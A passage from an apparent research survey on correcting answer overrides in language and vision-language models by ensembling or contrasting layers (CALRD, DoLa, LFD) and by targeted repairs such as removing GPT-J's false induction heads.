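| Qwen2.5-VL | 65.6 | 66.2 | 63.8 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3-VL | 75.6 | 76.1 | 75.3 | 77.4 |

CALRD gains 1.8 to 7.2 points over the normal output. It also beats DeCo and runs faster, adding 8% to the time per token in LLaVA-1.5, compared with 25% for DeCo. Choosing the layer separately for each token matters, since always using the layer three quarters of the way through LLaVA-1.6 gave 45.9%. On a test of object recognition without contradictory texts, CALRD raised the scores of all five models, so it doesn't seem to make them worse at ordinary questions.

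DoLa's small gains in four models are consistent with the arithmetic. When later layers override a correct answer, the model's output is already wrong, so strengthening the override doesn't lower accuracy, and DoLa can still fix other kinds of errors.

*MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong* comes closest to a real test on overrides, but it reports net accuracy, not how many overridden answers CALRD restores and how many corrected ones it loses. Its layer-by-layer analysis uses only questions that a model answered correctly five times when the accompanying text was accurate. That text states the right answer, so a model could have copied it without recognising anything in the picture. The paper also doesn't compare CALRD with simply leaving out the text.

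Some methods combine both approaches. *When Looking Is Not Enough* (2026) subtracts a middle layer where the eventual error tends to become fixed and adds another that tends to favour the correct token. *Spotlight and Shadow* (2026) subtracts shallow layers, which it found most prone to describing things that aren't in the picture. A method that can identify which layers to add and which to subtract without knowing the answer doesn't have to assume that later layers are always better or always worse.

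*LFD* (2025) applies ensembling to models that answer from retrieved documents, adding a selected middle layer to preserve information from those documents. *Vertical Fusion* (2026) trains a module to merge several layers of an image classifier, after finding that middle layers often correct the final layer's mistakes. Part of any gain may come from training the module rather than from merging the layers, as with exits that are trained together with a network.

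There is still no good test of whether ensembling layers corrects overrides in text-only language models. Such a test would use errors where the correct answer ranked first at a layer chosen in advance, and would count just as carefully the correct answers that the method makes wrong. As a control, researchers could add the middle layer's logits averaged over many questions, which reflect its general preferences but not the specific question. If that worked equally well, the gain would come from weakening a bias at the output, not from recovering an answer.

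### Repairing a known cause

Ensembling or contrasting layers can work even when no one knows why a model fails. A targeted repair changes the part that causes the error, so someone must first find that part. But it can leave the rest of the network's behaviour mostly unchanged, as when Halawi and colleagues removed GPT-J's false induction heads. Steering Leela away from cautious play was less precise, because the network then failed some puzzles it had solved before.

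Zhou and colleagues tried a much broader repair on the model that miscounted the legs of edited animals. They trained a copy of Qwen2.5-VL-3B on pairs of normal and edited pictures, which raised its accuracy on a set of these questions from 11.6% to 65.2%. Then they replaced groups of layers in the original model with the retrained versions. Replacing only the middle layers brought accuracy to 24.3%, and the largest improvement came from extending the replacement through the final 14 to 20 layers. The repair therefore relied heavily on late layers. But the training may have taught those layers to use the picture for the first time, so the result doesn't show that they had been discarding a correct count.

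Using labelled examples doesn't always work better than contrasting layers. Chuang and colleagues compared DoLa, which contrasts layers, with inference-time intervention, which uses labelled answers to find directions linked to truthfulness and steers the model along them. LLaMA-7B's answers were both truthful and informative 26.9% of the time normally, 40.8% with DoLa and 43.5% with the intervention. When the model only had to choose the best answer from a list, it scored 25.6% normally, 32.2% with DoLa and 25.9% with the intervention.

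GPT-J would allow a fairer comparison, because researchers have already identified some of the heads that copy false labels. They could use the same 14 datasets to compare averaging layer 16 with the output, removing those heads, and stopping at layer 16. Averaging would halve everything the late layers add, including useful corrections, while removing the heads would keep most of those corrections. If averaging worked as well as removing the heads, finding them would have little practical benefit for this kind of error.

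Repairs may also fail to transfer between models, even when the cause of an override in one of them is known. Da Silva and colleagues tested two kinds of steering vector, meant to replace solved examples in the prompt, on up to 36 models with tasks such as translating words and finding antonyms. Even after the researchers searched every layer for the best place to apply them, the vectors worked well in some models and poorly in others.
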